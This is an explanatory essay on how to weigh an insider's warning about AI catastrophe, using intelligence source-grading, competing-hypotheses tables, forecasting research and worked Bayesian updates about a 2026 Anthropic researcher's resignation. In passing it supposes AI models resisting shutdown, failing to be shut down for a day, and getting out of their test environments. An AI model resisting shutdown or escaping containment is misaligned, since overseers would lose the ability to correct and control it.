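Intelligence agencies have long weighed reports from informants whose motives and access they cannot fully check. Forecasters must similarly decide how far each new piece of news should move a probability. Both groups have turned their habits into procedures, and researchers have tested several of them.

### Grading the source and the information separately

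During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a code for grading reports, and NATO still uses a version of it. An officer grades the source with a letter and the information with a number.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
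| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends on the source's record, so someone who has never reported before gets an F, which is not a bad mark. The number depends on how well the report fits what the agency already knows. An officer can therefore record that a trusted source has passed on something implausible (A5), or that other sources have confirmed a report from a known liar (E1). Misjudging a source can have grave consequences. Some of the evidence used to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq came from an informant code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of working on biological weapons.

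A single grade for Jacob Coxon's whole thread would hide the differences between its claims. On the day he resigned, he would have been an F for reliability, since he had no public record of earlier reports. His claim that senior colleagues feared extinction might have started as a 3 for credibility and become a 1 when Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks confirmed it. His forecast that control could slip by the end of 2027 is probably a 6, because there is so little to compare it with.

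In practice, officers don't keep the two grades separate. Experiments in the 1960s and 1970s found that they mostly gave matching grades, such as A1, B2 and C3, and that they may use the letter as a guide to the number. Some matching is reasonable because reliable sources tend to send true reports. But if an officer lowers both grades because a claim sounds wild, the next reader sees two reasons to discount it when there is only one.

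People who read the grades are inconsistent too. In 1975, US Army researchers showed captains graded reports about pairs of camps and asked which camp was more likely to be attacked. The captains also gave a probability for each combination of grades from A1 to E5. In a third of cases, the probabilities did not support the choices. For example, a captain might treat an A3 report as stronger than a C1 report when choosing between camps, but give both grades the same probability. The vast majority of captains contradicted themselves at least sometimes.

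David Mandel, a Canadian defence researcher, and three colleagues published a small test in 2023 in which analysts judged the same graded reports twice. Their answers were more consistent when the grades matched, as in A1 or E5, than when they conflicted, as in A5 or E1. A larger follow-up tested 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 other people, using a new measure of consistency because the old one favoured extreme answers. People were most consistent when the grades partly matched, as in A3, and less so when they matched exactly or conflicted sharply. Both tests suggest that people struggle to judge reports consistently when the grades conflict sharply. Readers face a similar conflict when a well-placed insider predicts something that most experts think improbable.

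### Comparing rival explanations

Analysts use a different method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, to decide which explanation the evidence favours. Richards Heuer, who had worked for the CIA, developed it. The original description, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, recommends it for controversial questions, because it leaves an "audit trail" of what the analysts considered. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, list its eight steps:

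1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Make a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Rate how well they fit together, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings only. The hypothesis with the fewest points against it is the most likely.
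6. Check whether the result depends on how you interpreted a few critical items.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name the future events that would change them.

Here is how the table might look for three explanations of Coxon's resignation. The ratings are illustrations.

| Evidence | He saw a breach and is hiding it | He fears where the work is heading | He mainly wants attention |
|---|---|---|---|
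| He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Named colleagues said they share his fears | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Points against | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The public warning is not in the table because it fits all three explanations. Fear of where the work is heading fits the evidence in the table best, but this is a conclusion about Coxon, not about AI. He could sincerely fear a disaster that never comes. If the columns were "AI causes a catastrophe" and "AI does not", most of the rows would fit both about equally well.

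In an example from Mandel and colleagues, the scoring ranks a hypothesis that fits four pieces of evidence very well and one very badly below a hypothesis with almost no support and one mild point against it. The instructions also don't define "consistent" or make analysts consider how likely each hypothesis was at the start. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that the results will depart from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities, when those starting probabilities are far from equal. Most people who ask whether AI will cause a catastrophe this decade start out thinking one answer is much more likely than the other.

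Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just learned it and had to use it. The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a fictional man belonged to, using 12 facts about him, such as whether he had a job. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. Analysts who used the method missed the correct probabilities by an average of 26 percentage points. Those who worked however they liked missed by 21 points, and random guesses missed by 33. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the method helped.

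The method did help analysts see which facts were useful, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% with the method and 154% without it. Correcting each analyst's figures to add up to 100% reduced the average error by 35%. Averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61%. Averaging improved random numbers about as much, so most of that second gain came from cancelling out noise. But averaging the analysts' figures also ranked the tribes more accurately by likelihood, which averaging random numbers could not do.

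The facts about the fictional man were all certain, unlike the claims in an insider warning. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 people evidence that varied in source reliability and credibility. The method still did not make their probability judgments more coherent.

The British government's handbook contains one question that is still useful: "If this hypothesis were true, how likely would the evidence be?" If an analyst answers it with a number for each of two hypotheses, dividing one number by the other gives the likelihood ratio.

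### Base rates, small steps and keeping score

The best evidence on how to update comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers and their colleagues won it with the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers to forecast world events. A volunteer might estimate the probability that a president would leave office by a certain date, and could revise the estimate until the question closed.

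The organisers scored every forecast with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 2(1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.5. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance scores 0.02 if it doesn't happen and 1.62 if it does.

In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues analysed 515 of the forecasters on 481 questions. On average, the forecasters made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points when they changed their minds. A typical untrained forecaster scored 0.36, where lower is better. The paper's model predicted 0.33 for an otherwise typical forecaster who moved by only 10 points at a time, and 0.39 for one who moved by 31. Updating more often helped by about the same amount. The superforecasters, the top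 2% of each season, made 5.1 forecasts per question and moved by 11 points, but they worked in teams, which may have changed how they updated.

People who made small changes mostly had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. This doesn't mean that anybody can become more accurate by making smaller changes. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with changes of different sizes and found that changes 20% to 30% larger would have improved the final forecasts by about 0.3%, so the forecasters as a group had not been overreacting. The size of a change should depend on the evidence, and a likelihood ratio of 10 calls for a large one.

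Training is easier to recommend, because the researchers assigned it at random. About half the forecasters took a one-hour course on finding base rates, combining conflicting information and updating on news. Their accuracy improved by roughly 8% to 10% in each of the four seasons. The researchers report in Scientific American that the trained group went on to make smaller and more frequent changes to their forecasts, although the course was not meant to teach a particular pattern of updating.

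The questions in the tournament stayed open for a median of 81 days, so forecasters soon found out how well they had done. Scores are much less useful for judging forecasts of rare disasters. If no AI catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, someone who gave it a 5% chance will score 0.005 and someone who gave it 0.3% will score almost exactly 0. The gap between their scores on one ordinary election question could easily be larger than that.

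AI progress has also been unusually hard to forecast. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (November 2026) wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that both keep underestimating AI progress. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. OpenAI's AI solved one in September. Forecasts of harm depend partly on expected progress, though such misses don't prove that forecasters underestimate harm too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid. Anyone who relies on a low forecast of harm should check how much progress it assumes.

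### Turning a warning into questions

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that after Coxon's resignation, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He seems to have become more worried, but a reader can't tell from that sentence how worried he was before, how worried he is now, or when to conclude that he was wrong.

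Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, argues that a forecast should clearly define the event it predicts and state which observations would change it. He adds that attaching a date makes a further claim. Predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is different from predicting that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard, and that they will kill everyone by then. Multiplying guessed probabilities for each step can mislead, because the steps may depend on one another.

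Here is one way to turn four of Coxon's claims into questions that somebody could settle.

| Coxon's claim | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The people building AI fear it could kill everyone | Do at least one in ten research staff at Anthropic and OpenAI put the chance of extinction from AI by 2036 at 10% or more? | An anonymous survey by an outside body, with answers from at least half the staff, published by the end of 2027 |
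| Neither company is acting responsibly | Before 8 September 2026, did Anthropic skip a safety step that its own policy required, to keep up with a rival? | An admission by Anthropic, or a finding by a court, regulator or auditor, by the end of 2028 |
| AI will soon be able to hack anything | Will an AI system do at least $1 billion of damage by hacking, without a person choosing the target, by the end of 2027? | A government agency's estimate |
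| Control could slip by the end of 2027 | Will a developer try to shut down one of its models and fail for at least 24 hours by then? | A statement by the developer or a government |

The rules must also cover awkward cases. If nobody runs the survey, the first question should be void rather than count as a "no". The Forecasting Research Institute had asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, though many people would call it a restriction.

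Readers should also decide beforehand how each answer would change their beliefs. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030. She thinks a failed shutdown by the end of 2027 has a 20% chance if the catastrophe is coming and a 4% chance if it isn't. A failed shutdown should then raise her estimate to 21%, and its absence should lower it to 4.2%. The average of these two figures, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is her original 5%. Consistent beliefs always average out this way, so if she expects to be more worried whatever happens, she should already be more worried.

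Uneventful time also counts as evidence. If she thinks the danger is spread evenly over the period, two quiet years should reduce her 5% to about 2.7%, because a little over half of the period remains. A forecaster who keeps lowering such a number is therefore not necessarily biased. If she thinks the danger grows as AI improves, quiet years at the start should lower her estimate less.

### Whether forecasts moved after resignations

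Nobody appears to have published a careful comparison of forecasts before and after the departures of Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo in 2024. There is slightly more evidence for 2026, but not enough to isolate the effect of a resignation.

On 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon resigned, four leading AI models gave forecasts for a new dashboard. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030 was 0.47%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Human experts had given 0.3% on a similar question in May and June. The rise can't confidently be attributed to Coxon's warning, because the forecasters were different and the July break-ins happened in between. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

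A month later, traders on Polymarket, where people bet on future events, gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of October (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026). Two days earlier, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed had published their letter, so Coxon was not the only possible influence on the odds. The traders were also betting on what a company would do, not on how dangerous its models are.

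A fair test would be to ask the same forecasters the same question shortly before and after a resignation. Since few people know when a resignation is coming, somebody has to collect forecasts continuously. The new dashboard does this, so the next prominent departure should be easier to study.

Researchers could also ask forecasters how likely a serious incident at a company would be within a year if its head of safety resigned, and how likely if that person stayed. Alexander warns that such conditional forecasts don't reveal causes, because a resignation and an incident may both result from the same trouble. This limitation matters to a policymaker who wants to know whether persuading the person to stay would prevent the incident, but not to someone who only wants to know how much evidence a resignation provides.

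### Coxon's warning as three claims

The calculations below start on the morning of 8 September 2026, before Coxon's first post. Every prior and likelihood ratio is an illustration, meant for readers to replace with their own. Dividing the prior by the chance that the claim is false gives the prior odds. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, and dividing the new odds by one plus themselves gives the new probability.

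The first claim is that many staff at the leading companies privately hold these fears. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private (quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026)). If "many" means at least one in ten research staff, a forecaster might start with a prior of 50%, since the July staff letter had already shown some concern. The chance that Coxon would write this and that senior colleagues would back him under their own names might be 50% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false. That likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds from 1:1 to 10:1, and the probability from 50% to 91%.

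This ratio depends heavily on what "many" means. A worried minority could easily have produced the same replies, so a ratio of 2 seems more reasonable for the claim that most staff hold these fears. That raises a prior of 20% to only 33%.

The second claim, that Anthropic had already cut corners on safety to keep up with its rivals, has a prior of 10%. Coxon told Axios that he had seen nothing of the kind. He would almost certainly have said this if the claim were false, but he might still have had an 80% chance of saying it if the claim were true, because he worked there only briefly and might have missed the evidence. The likelihood ratio is 0.8, which lowers the probability to 8%.

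Someone could argue for a slightly higher ratio, because Coxon also described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pressing on. If that remark and his resignation together warrant a ratio of 1.2, they almost cancel out his reassurance, and the probability stays just below 10%.

The third claim, that AI will cause a catastrophe by the end of 2030, has a prior of 5%. Most of Coxon's evidence was already public, and a researcher with his convictions might well have resigned even if no catastrophe were coming. If the chance that he would give this warning is 60% with a catastrophe coming and 50% without one, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, which raises the probability to 6%.

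### Readers with other priors or more trust

Trust in insiders affects the ratios. The next table keeps the priors at 50%, 10% and 5% and shows the results for different levels of trust in Coxon and his colleagues.

| Claim | Less trusting reader | Middle case | More trusting reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many staff hold these fears | Ratio 3: 75% | Ratio 10: 91% | Ratio 20: 95% |
| Anthropic had cut corners | Ratio 0.95: 9.5% | Ratio 0.8: 8.2% | Ratio 0.5: 5.3% |
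| AI causes a catastrophe by the end of 2030 | Ratio 1.05: 5.2% | Ratio 1.2: 5.9% | Ratio 2: 9.5% |

The more trusting reader ends up more worried about a catastrophe but less worried about Anthropic's past conduct, because she believes both Coxon's warning and his report that he saw nothing wrong. Her ratio of 0.5 is probably too low, even if he is sincere, because it implies that he had an even chance of noticing and reporting any corner-cutting. That is a lot to expect from a few months in pretraining.

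The next table keeps the middle ratios and changes the priors.

| Claim | Low prior | Middle prior | High prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many staff hold these fears | 20% becomes 71% | 50% becomes 91% | 80% becomes 98% |
| Anthropic had cut corners | 5% becomes 4% | 10% becomes 8.2% | 30% becomes 26% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by the end of 2030 | 0.3% becomes 0.36% | 5% becomes 5.9% | 20% becomes 23% |

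On the first claim, the warning narrows the gap between the readers' low and high estimates from 60 points to 27. On the third claim, no reader moves by more than about three points, so those who disagreed before will still disagree.

Part of that disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe. The expert panel's 0.3% is for an event that kills a tenth of humanity. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), 272 experts in a survey gave a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. Those conditions are much easier to meet, so two people could agree about everything AI is likely to do and still start with priors of 0.3% and 20% because they defined catastrophe differently.

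A reader would need a ratio of 19 to raise the third claim from 5% to 50%, which means people like Coxon would have to be 19 times as likely to give such a warning when a catastrophe was coming as when it wasn't. That is hard to believe, because researchers in the industry had been giving similar warnings for years. A secret test result that showed a model resisting shutdown might justify that ratio, but the evidence would then be the result, which other people could examine.

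### Counting the July break-ins twice

Coxon cited the recent cyber incidents, the best-known of which was the break-in at Hugging Face. But Axios had already described that break-in as the previous week's news on 27 July, six weeks before his first post. A reader who followed the story had therefore included it in her prior by September.

Suppose the break-in has a ratio of 1.5 for the claim about catastrophe, and her 5% estimate already reflects it. Coxon's warning should then raise her estimate to 5.9%. If she counts the break-in again because he mentions it, she will reach 8.7%. If five people mention it and she counts it again each time, she will go from 5% to 29% without learning anything new, even if she gives no weight to their own opinions.

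The size of the audience can encourage the same mistake. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that earlier warnings failed to spread because people weren't yet receptive. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's mathematical breakthrough had changed that by September. If so, the thread's reach came largely from events that readers may have already taken into account.

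To avoid counting the same evidence twice, a reader can list the facts behind a warning, write down when she first heard each one, and cross out those already in her prior. Someone who first heard of the Hugging Face break-in when Coxon made the news in September should count it then, but only once, as evidence about OpenAI's models and not as a reason to trust Coxon.

The same check applies to Hubinger's reply. The ratio of 10 for the first claim already includes his agreement with Coxon, so multiplying by another ratio would count that agreement twice. His admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence is separate evidence, and it may be relevant to the third claim if the reader had assumed a plan existed.

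### When a small change is enough to act

Even a rise as small as 5% to 5.9% can change what someone ought to do. Suppose an official could spend $55 million on an inquiry into how well AI companies contain their models. A disaster would do $100 billion of damage, and the inquiry has a 1% chance of preventing it if it would otherwise happen. At 5%, the expected saving is 5% × 1% × $100 billion, or $50 million, which is less than the inquiry would cost. At 5.9%, the expected saving is about $59 million, which is enough to justify the inquiry.

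The warning changes the official's decision because her prior was already close to the point where an inquiry is worth its cost. If she had started at 0.3%, the same warning would have raised the expected saving from $3 million to less than $4 million, and she should not have paid for the inquiry. If she had started at 20%, she would have ordered one without any warning. People who argue over whether to act on Coxon's thread may be disagreeing about what they believed before it was posted.

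Critics object that this reasoning would justify acting on any alarm, so long as the stakes are high enough. US government agencies have recently valued preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that value, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of about $100 quadrillion, and removing a one-in-a-billion chance of them would be worth about $100 million. Any stranger with a frightening story could claim odds of one in a billion. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades someone to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward later. However unlikely the victim thinks the promise is, the mugger can offset that doubt by naming a bigger reward.

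One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. Any exact cut-off is arbitrary, but the figures in Coxon's case are well above where most people would put it. People ordinarily act on risks of 5%, or even 0.3%. Homeowners, for example, insure against fires that strike fewer than one house in a hundred each year. The objection therefore holds only if the estimates in Coxon's case are too high. Someone who raises their estimate of the probability of extinction because extinction would be so terrible is making the mugger's argument, since the size of a disaster is a reason to care about its probability but isn't evidence of what that probability is.

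Cass Sunstein has made a different objection to acting on worst cases, that precautions carry risks too. The temporary ban on improving models that Coxon suggested might delay medical research or give the lead to a less careful developer. Supporters of fast progress can also describe enormous losses, and by the same reasoning a tiny chance of those would justify ignoring him. The risks of the precaution therefore have to be counted as well. An inquiry has few such risks and is easy to stop, while a ban could do a lot of damage if the fear behind it were mistaken, so it is reasonable to open an inquiry on evidence far too weak for a ban.

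An inquiry also needs specific questions to investigate. Forlini complains that Coxon named no project to shut down and no leaders who should step down, and asks what people are supposed to do. An official can answer part of that herself by choosing questions that records could settle. Investigators with access to Anthropic's test records could resolve the claim about cutting corners in weeks. They could find out how often models have got out of their test environments and how long it took anyone to notice, though not whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030.

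If officials opened an inquiry after every famous resignation, more people would resign in public to get one, and the average warning would be less informative. An official who can afford five inquiries a year has to rank warnings by how much each inquiry could reduce the danger per dollar spent. A warning from a little-known tester who names a skipped safety check, and the records that would prove it, could well rank above Coxon's, even if almost nobody has read the tester's post.
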